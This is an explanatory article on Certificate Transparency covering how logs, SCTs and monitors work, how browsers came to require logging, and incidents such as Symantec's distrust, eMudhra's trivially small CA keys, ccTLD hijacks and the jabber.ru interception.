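Let's Encrypt sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the certificates that connect it to a root. Each log checks the signatures in the chain and stores the whole chain, because the responsible CA could avoid blame if the log stored only the precertificate. The log does not check whether the owner of example.com wanted the certificate, and it may accept certificates that have expired or that the CA has revoked.

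Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which contains the log's identifier, the time in milliseconds, and a signature over the time, the certificate's contents and a hash of the issuing CA's public key. The SCT commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to the log's tree within a fixed period.

Let's Encrypt now removes the poison extension, inserts the SCTs, signs the final certificate and delivers it to example.com, which can use it by 09:01. A site can also send SCTs separately when a browser connects, or inside a revocation status message from the CA. Both of those methods may require changes to the site's server software, while any server can send a certificate that already contains the SCTs. According to Mozilla's developer documentation, also titled *Certificate Transparency*, most certificates in active use have contained their SCTs since June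 2021.

When someone visits a site, the browser checks names, dates and signatures as usual. It then removes the SCTs from the certificate to recover the contents that the logs signed, and verifies each log's signature with a public key from the browser's list of approved logs. The browser doesn't contact any log at this point. Browsers generally require SCTs from at least two logs, so a dishonest CA would need help from more than one log operator.

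Some time before 09:00 on Tuesday, each log adds the new entry to its tree and signs a new tree head. The certificate can then be found by monitors, which are services that read every new entry in the logs they follow. Anyone can run a monitor. It fetches the latest tree head, checks the signature, downloads the new entries and confirms that they lead to the signed root. A monitor with a full copy of the log can do this by recomputing the whole tree. A monitor without a full copy asks for a consistency proof and checks that the new entries produce the matching hashes in it.

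The monitor also searches the entries for domain names its users have subscribed to. If the owner of example.com is a subscriber, the monitor sends them a message about the new certificate. They requested this one, so they can ignore it. If they hadn't requested it, they could ask Let's Encrypt to revoke it, with the CA's own signature as evidence.

RFC 6962 also describes auditors, which can check a log without reading all of it. An auditor starts with a little signed data, such as an SCT or two tree heads, and asks for the proof that should connect it to the log's other records. In this example, an auditor with the certificate and its SCT could ask for an inclusion proof on Tuesday. If the log cannot provide one after its deadline has passed, the SCT is evidence that the log broke its promise to include the certificate.

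### Why an SCT is only a promise

Under the 2011 plan, each certificate would have come with a full inclusion proof for the browser to check, rather than an SCT. A log cannot produce an inclusion proof until it has given the entry a fixed place in the tree. A reliable log runs on several machines in different places, and they must all agree on the order of the entries first. In a 2014 article, Laurie estimates that this could take hours or possibly days when networks or servers fail. The CA would have had to keep its customer waiting until the proof was ready to go in the certificate, and CAs found that unacceptable.

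Signing an SCT takes under a millisecond. The log must first save the certificate in more than one place, because losing it would break the promise to include it, but the order of entries can be settled later. The deadline for this is the maximum merge delay (MMD), usually 24 hours according to the Certificate Transparency project site. Operators want time to recover from failures, so they prefer a long delay, but the people who run monitors want a short one because a log operator helping a dishonest CA would presumably use all the time available. An intruder who controls only a CA cannot slow the log down.

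The designers also considered a much slower and safer version, in which the log would return both a proof of inclusion and evidence that monitors had seen the certificate and had time to object. This would have made CT preventive, but it would have required a waiting period for every certificate on the web.

According to RFC 6962, a misissued certificate can be in use for at most one MMD before readers of the log can find it. The revised standard, RFC 9162 (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, December 2021), doubles this limit because a log may answer readers with a tree head that is up to one MMD old. In the example, with the usual MMD of 24 hours, the log could add the certificate just before 09:00 on Tuesday but keep serving a tree head from a moment earlier until almost 09:00 on Wednesday. The certificate could therefore stay hidden for up to 48 hours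 without the log breaking any rule.

Two days is short compared with the delay in the 2011 attack. Mass interception in Iran began 25 days after the intruder created the false Google certificate, so if the certificate had been in a public log, Google would have had more than three weeks to find it and warn browser makers. But an attacker who knew about the logs would probably act much faster, and could copy a mailbox well within two days.

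The harder problem is that a log might never add the certificate at all. A valid SCT shows that the log's key signed a commitment to add the certificate, but not that the certificate is in the tree, so someone has to check later. In an early guide, the Certificate Transparency project expected most auditors to be part of browsers, which would send batches of SCTs for checking in the background. However, a browser that asks a log about example.com's certificate reveals to the log's operator which site its user has visited. In their 2026 study, Treitz and Künnemann found no browser that checks inclusion proofs itself, and they cite privacy and efficiency as the reasons.

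RFC 9162 partly solves this by letting a website send the inclusion proof along with its certificate, so the browser could check it without telling anyone. But Treitz and Künnemann know of no implementation of the new version, and browsers still follow RFC 6962, although the IETF has formally replaced it. RFC 6962 describes logs as "untrusted" because readers can check everything a log does, whereas RFC 9162 calls each log a "trusted third party" for now, mainly because a log could show different versions of itself to different readers.

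### What the proofs leave open

Consistency proofs protect a log's history only from the time somebody first saved a tree head. A monitor reading a log for the first time can confirm that the entries match the current signed root, but to check whether the operator rewrote the log last week, it needs a tree head saved before then. It can get that tree head from anybody, because the log's signature shows that the tree head is authentic.

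A log's operator can also switch the log off. RFC 9162 recommends that the operator stop taking new entries, publish a final signed tree head, and keep the log online until all its certificates have expired or are in other logs. Closures are normal. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt would stop adding to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. Let's Encrypt now offers only logs with a newer interface for reading the data, the Static CT API (*Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*). After a closure, the entries survive only where somebody has copied them, and anyone can check a stranger's copy against the final tree head.

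A log's proofs do not show whether an entry is legitimate. If DigiNotar's systems had sent the false *.google.com certificate to a log, the certificate would have had a valid chain, SCT and inclusion proof, just like Google's real certificates. Google would have recognised it as false because Google had never bought anything from DigiNotar, but neither the log nor most other readers could have done so.

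The proofs also don't ensure that anyone reads the log. "Logs are useful only if someone is watching them", Laurie wrote in 2014. He gave this as a reason to keep out certificates that browsers would reject anyway, since they could make a log too large to watch. The owner of a small site who has never heard of monitors gains little from the logging of a false certificate unless someone else notices it. RFC 9162 warns that attackers can also use the logs to find subdomains that would otherwise be hard to discover, and the names may reveal what software a company runs.

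An owner who finds a false certificate still has to get it revoked. Both versions of the standard leave this to the existing arrangements between owners, CAs and browser makers, and say that the CA might refuse.

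## Why do certificate authorities log their certificates?

CAs log their certificates because the major browsers reject any certificate without proof of logging, and a rejected certificate is hard to sell. They have no separate duty to do so. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, issuing an unlogged certificate is not misissuance and does not break the rules of Chrome's root program, but the certificate "will simply fail to validate".

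The same rule constrains an intruder who breaks into a CA today and signs a false certificate for Google. Chrome, Safari and Firefox would refuse the certificate unless it was logged, and once it was logged, Google could find it, probably within a day or two. This is true even if the CA is dishonest or doesn't notice the break-in. The intruder could still use an unlogged certificate against software that does not check for SCTs.

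### What the browsers require

Chrome requires SCTs from two different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three logs for one valid for longer. Two will be enough for every new certificate once the maximum lifetime drops to 100 days in March 2027. At least two of the logs must have different operators. At least one must still be in good standing with Chrome when the user visits the site, but the others may have been retired since they signed.

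FreeIPA's *Using Certificate Transparency logs* (2026), a training guide, shows a Let's Encrypt certificate with two signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), one from a Cloudflare log and one from a DigiCert log. Two SCTs are enough because Let's Encrypt's certificates last at most 90 days. Chrome would reject the certificate if both SCTs had come from Cloudflare logs. The certificate would still work if the Cloudflare log were later retired, but it would fail if both logs were.

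Apple's numbers are the same. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021) announced them for certificates issued from 21 April 2021. It also announced a cap on how many SCTs from one operator count, which again makes two operators the minimum. Apple at first left the operator rule out of its software to avoid conflicts with other browsers. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) summarises Firefox's requirement as "essentially, 2 SCTs".

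All three browsers stop enforcing these rules if they go too long without an up-to-date list of approved logs. The limit is 70 days for Chrome and Firefox and 60 days for Apple devices, according to an exchange with an Apple engineer in Tong (2026), *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*. Without a limit, an old browser would start rejecting good certificates as new logs replaced the ones on its list. But an attacker who could block a device's updates past the limit could use an unlogged certificate against it. That risk seems tolerable, since a browser that far out of date probably has worse security holes.

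The browsers apply the rule only to public CAs, so a company can run a private CA for its own machines without logging the certificates. But Chrome makes no exception for site owners who want a public certificate and a secret domain name. Chromium's Certificate Transparency documentation explains that any method of hiding names would also let attackers and untrustworthy CAs hide certificates.

### From a green bar to a failed connection

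Browser makers introduced the requirement in stages over ten years:

| Start | Browser | Certificates covered | Result if SCTs are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Chrome | Extended validation | No green bar |
| 1 June 2016 | Chrome | All new ones from Symantec | Possible warning page |
| After 30 April 2018 | Chrome | All new ones from public CAs | Connection fails |
| 15 October 2018 | Apple | All new ones from public CAs | Connection fails |
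| February 2025 | Firefox (desktop) | All from CAs in Mozilla's program | Connection fails |

For an extended-validation (EV) certificate, the CA also checks which organisation is applying. Browsers used to show that organisation's name in green in the address bar, and CAs charged more for these certificates. Symantec sold EV certificates for $995 a year and its cheapest ordinary ones, under another brand, for $10.95, according to Netcraft's *Thousands short-changed by EV certificates that don't display correctly in Chrome*. Chrome's first logging rule removed the green bar for unlogged EV certificates but still let the sites load. The rule covered certificates issued from 1 January 2015, though Chrome only began applying it that March.

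Even with more than a year's notice, many CAs failed to meet the requirement. Netcraft found over 10,000 EV certificates, 5% of the total, without the green bar that summer. Some had no SCTs, some had too few, and some had SCTs with malformed signatures. Google had exempted older certificates that were already in a log, but a bug on its side left some of them off the exemption list. It was sensible to find these faults while the only penalty for a site was losing its green bar.

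CAs also had hardly any logs to choose from. The debate that Laurie (2014) started with *Proposed changes to EV/CT Plan* revealed that most CAs had only one option outside Google, a log run by an engineer named Matt Palmer. Some participants wanted to recommend independent logs rather than require them, and Laurie had leaned that way too. Others argued that without a requirement, a CA and a log operator could conspire to hide a certificate. Ryan Sleevi, of the Chrome team, considered this a real danger because many CAs wanted to run logs themselves. Google kept the requirement but relaxed it for the first months. It later required one SCT from a Google log and one from another operator's log. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, replaced this with the present rule, which allows the SCTs to come from any two operators.

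CAs had to correct their mistakes much faster once a missing SCT caused connections to fail. In April 2021, two days after Apple began requiring a third SCT for longer-lived certificates, someone told the CA GlobalSign that it was still issuing these certificates with only two. GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021) reports that connections were failing as a result. Apple did not need to investigate GlobalSign or decide on a penalty.

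Firefox began enforcing CT nearly seven years after Chrome. A former Mozilla engineer had criticised CT as complicated and of modest benefit, and Keeler did not really disagree, but still considered it useful. By 2025 the change required almost no work from websites, because their certificates already had SCTs for Chrome and Safari. Keeler's announcement dates enforcement to Firefox 135, but Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) gives version 136, and version 145 for Firefox for Android. An unconfirmed bug report, *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, describes Firefox for Android 145 loading a test site that has no SCTs.

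### Symantec's test certificates

Symantec had bought the certificate businesses of VeriSign, Thawte and others, and held about 30% of the market, according to an estimate in Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017). On 14 September 2015, its Thawte brand issued an EV precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google had found the precertificate in logs run by Google and DigiCert. Symantec had created it during an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think that users had been at risk.

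Symantec investigated and admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations including Google and the browser maker Opera. But Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. The unregistered domains mattered less, since they had no visitors to deceive and industry rules had allowed such tests until April 2014. The miscount was more worrying because Symantec had all its own records, with no intruder deleting them, yet its first count missed certificates that Google found in the logs.

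Symantec's testing staff could use old tools to get certificates without the usual review, a practice that Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* traces back to 2009. Symantec dismissed three employees. Google responded by requiring Symantec to publicly log every new certificate from 1 June 2016, not just Extended Validation (EV) certificates.

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported that he had searched the logs for certificates containing words such as "test" and "example" and found about 270 that looked suspicious, from several CAs. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean company that checked applicants and issued certificates on its behalf. *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) gives Symantec's account. Its system had flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers had overridden the flags. Symantec suspended CrossCert on the day of Ayer's report, and the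 next day it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid. The latest audit had missed all 127 because none dated from the year it covered; they were issued before June 2012 or after June 2016. To save money, the auditors had also left out some of the CAs that CrossCert could issue from.

Symantec had three other partners with the same powers, and audits were its main check on them too. One of them, Certsuperior, used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. By March Google was writing of "at least 30,000" certificates (ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* reproduces the notice), while Symantec insisted the number was 127. The two figures seem to measure different things. Symantec counted the certificates it knew to be wrong, while Google's figure roughly matches the total issued by the four partners, whose checks nobody could now rely on.

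Symantec refused to revoke them all. Medin argued that revocation disrupts customers and should be reserved for "clear security risks", and promised to recheck the certificates instead. Sleevi replied by asking whether Symantec thought it could ignore rules it disagreed with. Google had the better case under the rules, which require a CA to revoke any certificate it learns it issued improperly. But Symantec was right that mass revocation would be disruptive, and the browser makers took more than a year to withdraw trust.

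Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in steps. Symantec had to have another CA issue its new certificates by December 2017. Google (2017) scheduled Chrome 66, due around 17 April 2018, to reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70 rejected the rest that October. The June 2016 cut-off matches the start of compulsory logging, so the certificates that Chrome accepted longest were those that outsiders could inspect. Symantec sold the business to its competitor DigiCert for $950 million and a 30% stake. DigiCert offered free replacements, and a month before the final date, Rowley (2018), writing for the company, estimated that 1–2% of popular domains were still affected.

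Mozilla's record lists 15 issues that it upheld. Public logs clearly exposed the two that involved test certificates. Many of the others concerned poor audits, outdated algorithms or badly supervised partners. These came to light mainly through audit reports, Symantec's own disclosures and public questioning. The logs gave outsiders the first solid evidence, but that alone would probably not have been enough to remove a CA as large as Symantec.

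### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Later removals had less to do with false certificates. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large American CA, citing years of compliance failures and broken commitments in Entrust's public incident reports. In the best-known incident, Entrust left a required link to its policy document out of tens of thousands of EV certificates. The omission put no visitors in danger, but Entrust kept issuing the faulty certificates after it knew about it, and at first declined to revoke them. Mozilla also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates that November.

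In May 2025 Google announced the same treatment for Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. It again cited compliance failures and improvements that the CAs had promised but not made. As with Entrust, Google based its decision on how the CAs had handled incidents, rather than on evidence that they had helped an impostor.

In these three removals, Chrome used the logs for a different purpose, to date the certificates. It continued to accept Entrust certificates whose earliest SCT was from 11 November 2024 or before, and set the limit for the other two CAs at 31 July 2025. Existing certificates could therefore be used until they expired, and site owners avoided the sudden failures that DigiNotar's customers had faced. The date inside a certificate would have been a weaker test because the CA writes it. Symantec, for instance, had backdated a certificate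 for a customer around the end of 2013. An SCT's date comes from the log, so a CA could not backdate it without help from log operators.

### The power of the browser makers

A few companies can now put a CA out of business, and they also choose the logs. Apple may reject or retire any log "at its discretion". Google decides which logs Chrome accepts, and Firefox takes its list from Google's. Google also runs a CA, so it has power over its competitors. In 2017 a commenter in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove* wondered whether this explained Google's severity towards Symantec. Another thought it more likely that Symantec had broken the rules.

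The usual defence is that the browser makers act in public. They expect a CA that makes a mistake to publish a report on what went wrong, and anyone may question it. Mozilla's record of the Symantec case lists each charge, Symantec's reply and Mozilla's conclusion. Mozilla dropped two charges after hearing from Symantec. It also conceded that it had not objected to the company's bad audit results when it received them, and so could not fairly act on those alone. Gervase Markham (2017) of Mozilla forwarded Google's proposals to a public forum, and later asked its members whether Firefox should act sooner than Chrome. Markham described this as "leading on compatibility risk", because sites that worked in Chrome would have failed in Firefox. A browser maker that removes CAs too readily may lose users, although this is less of a concern for a dominant browser than for a small one.

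This defence is only partly convincing. Outsiders can criticise a decision, but a CA has no independent body to appeal to. Some discussion is also private. Google showed Symantec a proposal before publishing it, and Mozilla had privately agreed that a dormant CA run by Intel did not need audits. Having several browser makers also gives a CA little protection, because most sites need to work in every major browser, so removal from one is enough to drive customers away.

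Even so, the new arrangement is probably safer than the old one. When a browser maker treats a CA unfairly, the CA and its customers know at once and can object, whereas in 2011 most of the people whose email an impostor was reading did not know it was happening.

### What made enforcement possible

Browser makers had a reason to require logging because false certificates harm their users. CAs, by contrast, sell to websites, which may care more about price and convenience. Browser makers could also change the rules for all their users through an ordinary software update, without asking CAs or websites to agree.

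The check takes little work. Keeler notes that Firefox can skip the "complicated Merkle tree stuff" and treat SCTs as extra signatures. The browser does not have to judge whether the CA behaved well.

Sites could also switch CAs. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) told Symantec's customers that they could get a new certificate from any trusted CA. This worked because browsers accept any trusted CA for any site, the same weakness that had allowed the attack through DigiNotar. If each site had been tied to one CA, removing Symantec would have cut off all of its customers.

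The threat of removal also had to be believable. Browser makers had removed DigiNotar, a small CA, but a CA with almost a third of the market might have expected them to hold back. They made the threat credible by removing Symantec in stages over several browser releases, with dates announced months ahead, so that most sites had replaced their certificates before the last stage.

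## What has Certificate Transparency caught, and what has it missed?

In 2015 Google found Symantec's test precertificate for google.com within four days. Most cases since then have gone less well, and in two of them the evidence was public for about a year and a half before anyone noticed it.

| Case | Time until someone noticed | Who noticed | What the logs contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec's google.com precertificate, 2015 | 4 days at most | Google | The precertificate itself |
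| Interception at jabber.ru, 2023 | 6 months | An administrator who saw an expiry error | Nothing at first, then a start date |
| Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1, 2024–25 | 18 months | A member of a public mailing list | The certificates, long unread |
| eMudhra's weak keys, 2025–26 | 17 months | A researcher known as Wayne | Evidence that most browsers were safe |
| Hijacks of .gh, .sl and .as, 2026 | 6 to 12 days | Google | Further victims |

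### Eight private keys below 256

eMudhra is an Indian CA. On 17 October 2026 Wayne told it and the main browser makers that the private keys of eight of its intermediate CAs were exposed. As proof, Wayne had signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. A website about the incident, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), offers the signatures for download, and anyone can check them against the public keys in eMudhra's certificates.

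Six of the intermediates could sign website certificates and two could sign certificates for software publishers. Another CA, Sectigo, had also signed all eight with one of its own roots in May 2025. Software that had never included eMudhra's root could therefore accept a forged certificate if it trusted that Sectigo root.

The security researcher Scott Helme repeated the attack on a laptop in under a second. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) lists the private keys as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

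These are elliptic-curve keys. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q*:

*Q* = *d* × *G*

Here *G* is a fixed starting point that everyone uses, and *d* × *G* means *d* copies of *G* added together. A toy curve shows how this works. It uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 16, with arithmetic that wraps round at 17 as a clock's wraps round at 12, and it consists of the points (*x*, *y*) for which *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2. Starting from *G* = (5, 1), the addition rule gives:

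- 1 × *G* = (5, 1)
- 2 × *G* = (6, 3)
- 3 × *G* = (10, 6)
- 4 × *G* = (3, 1)

If a certificate contains the public key (3, 1), anyone can find that point fourth in this list and conclude that the private key is 4.

Every key on the toy curve is easy to find because the curve has so few points. P-384, the curve that eMudhra used, has about 10¹¹⁵ points. The owner of a key can still compute *d* × *G* quickly by doubling repeatedly (*G*, 2*G*, 4*G*, 8*G*, ...) and then adding the points whose multipliers sum to *d*. This takes fewer than 800 additions in total, even for the largest *d*. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to find *d* from *d* × *G*. For a randomly chosen *d*, the best known method needs around 2¹⁹² steps, which would take roughly 10³² years at a billion billion steps a second.

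But that only holds if *d* could be anywhere in the range. Each of eMudhra's keys was 47 zero bytes followed by one nonzero byte, so an attacker had to try at most 255 points.

With the number 4, an attacker could put their own public key in a certificate for example.com, name eMudhra's intermediate "EM OV TLS CA - G3C" as the issuer, and sign it. The intermediate's certificate was public, so the attacker could attach a copy, and every signature in the chain would verify. The attacker would still have to intercept the victim's connection.

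### A rehearsal that went wrong

eMudhra created the keys on 30 April 2025 in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure that uses hardware security modules. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's preliminary explanation from Mozilla's bug tracker. The hardware first generated strong keys, as it should. eMudhra meant to export these keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, because some customers had rules about where their data could be. It therefore added a rehearsal of the export to the script, which encrypted each key, decrypted it again and re-imported it.

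The re-imported keys should have matched the originals, but they were the tiny numbers instead. The hardware now held two keys with the same label for each CA, and staff used the weak one to request the certificate. eMudhra's root signed the request, and eMudhra also sent it to Sectigo.

At the start of November the exact fault in the code was still unclear, and eMudhra had hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. Hochstein finds it ironic that a test and a customer's security requirement both contributed to the failure. Before eMudhra gave its account, Ben Cartwright-Cox, director of the network-data company BGP.tools, guessed that example code had leaked into production.

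### What the missing entries showed

Google could quickly reassure Chrome's users about the previous 17 months by pointing out, as Helme reports, that no website certificate from the eight CAs had ever appeared in a CT log. Chrome would have rejected a forged certificate without SCTs, and one with SCTs would be in the logs, so Chrome had not accepted a forgery.

This was an unusually easy case. According to eMudhra, the affected intermediates had not issued any publicly trusted certificates to customers, so even one log entry would have been suspicious. If the weak keys had belonged to a busy CA, someone would have had to separate the forgeries from thousands of genuine certificates using the CA's own records, which were incomplete at DigiNotar.

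The conclusion also assumes that the logs published every certificate for which they issued SCTs. A forger who conspired with two log operators, or stole their signing keys, could have obtained SCTs without the certificate appearing in either log. There is no sign of this, and choosing a different target would have been easier.

*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* gives the same reassurance about Edge, Safari and Firefox, which seems slightly too strong for Firefox. Firefox for Android did not enforce CT until November 2025, so a forged certificate without SCTs could probably have worked there for about the first six months. It could probably also have worked in any browser too out of date to enforce CT.

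The logs are no help with the two CAs for software publishers, because the browsers' logging rule covers only website certificates.

### Programs that never ask for an SCT

Most programs that make secure connections are not browsers. Helme's examples include the download tool curl, the programming languages Python, Go and Java, and the installers and build systems that fetch other software. By default, most of these programs trust a list of roots stored on the machine and check neither revocation nor CT. A forged certificate could be particularly damaging when used against installers, since many of them download a script and run it without checking a separate signature. The attacker's code would then run on the victim's machine, often with full administrator rights.

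For these programs, the lack of log entries is no evidence at all. A forger attacking curl had no reason to log the certificate, so the logs would look the same whether or not an attack had taken place:

P(no log entry | successful attack on Chrome) ≈ 0

P(no log entry | successful attack on curl) ≈ 1

Evidence of an attack on curl would have to come from elsewhere, such as recorded network traffic, which few people keep for 17 months. eMudhra has also stated that its infrastructure and customer data were not compromised. That may well be true, but an attacker could have worked out the keys without breaking into eMudhra, so the statement doesn't help establish whether anyone used them.

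Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) describes the company's search for attempts to exploit the weak keys. AiSeek's summary of that post, *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), reports that Cloudflare saw about 22,000 connection attempts with the keys in one week. In about 160 of them, the certificate was for a different name from the one requested. Some attempts presumably came from people testing whether their own software was safe, and the count does not show how many attackers there were or whether any succeeded.

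Repairing all this software is much slower than updating a browser. Filippo Valsorda, who helps maintain Go's cryptography, predicted a cleanup "bigger than Heartbleed", the 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of many web servers. He expected a long tail of household devices, forgotten Linux machines and tools with their own copies of the root list. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this prediction and a warning from Apple about Macs. Apple had blocked the certificates on its devices, but several command-line tools on the Mac, including curl, use a separate file of roots and ignore both the block and revocation. Users who did not want to wait for a system update had to edit that file themselves.

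### Why nobody had tried the number 4

The certificates were public for almost the whole period, and testing for a small private key takes a fraction of a second. The problem went unnoticed partly because a weak public key looks normal. Helme notes that the point 4 × *G* is a valid point on the curve and passes every structural check. The only way to find out that the private key is small is to try small private keys, and apparently nobody thought this was worth doing for a CA that had passed its audits.

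Domain owners had no reason to look either, because these intermediates had issued no certificates for their domains. Checking every CA's public key against the first few hundred multiples of *G* would have taken very little computation, but nobody was responsible for doing it.

There was also a warning on 29 May 2025, when eMudhra published revocation lists whose signatures did not verify. The lists were for six new intermediates with the same names as the six weak website CAs. Sectigo noticed and emailed eMudhra on 3 June, but eMudhra's spam filter quarantined the message. A second email got through two days later. In the public incident report, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the company explained that staff had signed the lists manually with the wrong keys. eMudhra published new lists on 6 June, promised to automate the process, and asked for the report to be closed. Mozilla closed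 it after a final call for comments.

The "wrong" keys that signed the earlier revocation lists were probably the original strong keys, which had the same labels as the weak ones. A revocation list verifies only if it is signed with the private key that matches the CA's certificate, and the certificates contained the weak public keys. So when eMudhra corrected the lists, it must have signed them with 4, 56 and the other small numbers. eMudhra has not confirmed this explanation, but it fits the company's later account.

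If so, outsiders found a symptom of the fault within about five weeks of the ceremony and made the CA explain it in public. But the CA gave a plausible procedural explanation, and nobody seems to have asked why the hardware held a second set of keys.

### From the first report to November 2026

Browser makers reacted quickly once they knew. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says that Chrome's root program received Wayne's report at 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October. Chrome blocked the keys that evening. Blocking the keys instead of particular certificates also covered the versions that Sectigo had signed. Dennis Jackson of Mozilla reports in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla heard at 20:06 and had finished blocking the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft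 on 20 October. eMudhra says it revoked the intermediates within 14 hours of confirming the problem.

Mozilla made the incident public on 20 October. It also removed eMudhra's affected root from the list that many other programs copy from Firefox, because those programs, unlike Firefox, cannot block an individual intermediate. Mozilla acknowledged that the removal would make some genuine sites unreachable in those programs. Its bug tracker links the eMudhra case to complaints about two Indian government websites that later failed to load.

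On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced it would leave the global website-certificate business. Greig (2026) notes in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that India had very few other CAs that the major browsers trusted. India's IT ministry had already opened an investigation before the announcement, according to IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026). Officials said the effect on Indian websites was limited and temporary, and that the company's domestic digital signatures were safe.

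After eMudhra's withdrawal, browser makers still wanted to know whether the company had made the same mistake with other keys. In early November the Chrome Root Program said in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) that eMudhra had not convincingly answered questions about how it handled keys. Chrome would therefore also stop accepting certificates under the company's other root if their earliest SCT was from after 16 November. Google's decision seems right to both methodical and lenient critics of CAs, because a company that could not tell its strong keys from its weak ones for 17 months is poorly placed to vouch for the rest.

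The main public report, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), was still open on 10 November, with requests for information outstanding. eMudhra has promised a full analysis of the cause, including why its controls failed to detect the weak keys.

### Valid certificates for hijackers

A few weeks before the eMudhra disclosure, attackers obtained false certificates for Google domains. They broke into the companies that operate three national domain endings, .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), and changed the DNS records of sites under them. Google said it had "no reason to believe" the CAs did anything wrong, according to *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (Markovic, 2026).

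The CAs relied on DNS to check who controlled each domain, and false DNS records directed them to the attackers. Checking from several places did not help, because the records were false at the source and every vantage point would have received the same ones. A CAA record would not have helped much either, since an attacker who controls a domain's DNS can change that record too.

The Australian publication iTnews counted 32 certificates by comparing the CT logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* summarises the results. The attackers seem to have taken over .gh on 22 September, .sl on 25 September and .as on 27 September, and in each case they got most of their certificates within about 90 minutes. Let's Encrypt and Sectigo's ZeroSSL service issued some of them, including wildcard certificates.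 Nobody has independently reproduced the count, and it would leave out any false certificate missing from Chrome's blocklist.

Google disclosed the attacks on 6 October and said it had learned of them the week before, between six and 12 days after the first certificate was issued. It has not said how it found out, but after blocking the certificates for its own domains, it used log data to find other organisations that the same attackers had probably targeted, including several large brands and popular online services. It blocked those certificates too and contacted the owners where it could. Some of these organisations may not have known about the attack until then, and without the logs Google would have had no obvious way to find them.

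Even so, Google said it could not guarantee that it had found every affected domain. In the log, a certificate for a hijacked domain looks the same as a genuine one. An investigator can search for certificates under .gh from the hours of the hijack, but some of those will be ordinary renewals, and only the domain's owner can tell which. Google could do this for its own domains, but it could only guess for a domain owned by, for example, a small business in Accra that does not use a monitor.

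Google also wants CAs to stop relying on old domain checks. A CA can currently reuse a successful check for a period, so a hijacker may be able to request more certificates after the owner has recovered the domain. Those certificates would also appear in the logs, but again only the owner would know they were false.

### Public entries that nobody read

In 2023 someone intercepted traffic to jabber.ru, a Russian chat service with servers at the hosting companies Hetzner and Linode in Germany. The Russian researcher ValdikSS published an investigation that October, *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP (Jabber) messaging service*. The interceptors had obtained several certificates for the service's domains from Let's Encrypt, beginning on 18 April. A machine they placed in front of the servers decrypted users' connections and forwarded them.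 The interceptors presumably passed Let's Encrypt's domain check by answering in the server's place. They could probably have fooled a CA however many locations it checked from, because all the traffic reached the server through them.

Let's Encrypt logged these certificates as usual, so the evidence was public from April, but nobody at jabber.ru was watching the logs. An administrator discovered the interception on 16 October only because the interceptors had forgotten to renew one of their certificates and users' software reported that it had expired. ValdikSS confirmed interception from at least 21 July and thought it might have started in April. The investigation concluded that German authorities had most likely ordered the two companies to carry it out, though this remains unproven.

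Once somebody had a reason to look, the log entries gave the earliest possible date for the attack and showed that the interceptors had held valid certificates for six months. An alert in April could have exposed the operation before most of the interception. But a domain owner who also used Let's Encrypt might have mistaken the alert for a routine renewal unless they compared the new certificate's public key with their own.

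Lack of resources cannot explain the second case, which involved Cloudflare. Cloudflare uses its address 1.1.1.1 for a public service that looks up domain names. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An impostor who had one of these certificates and was able to intercept users' traffic could have read or altered their encrypted lookups. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not.

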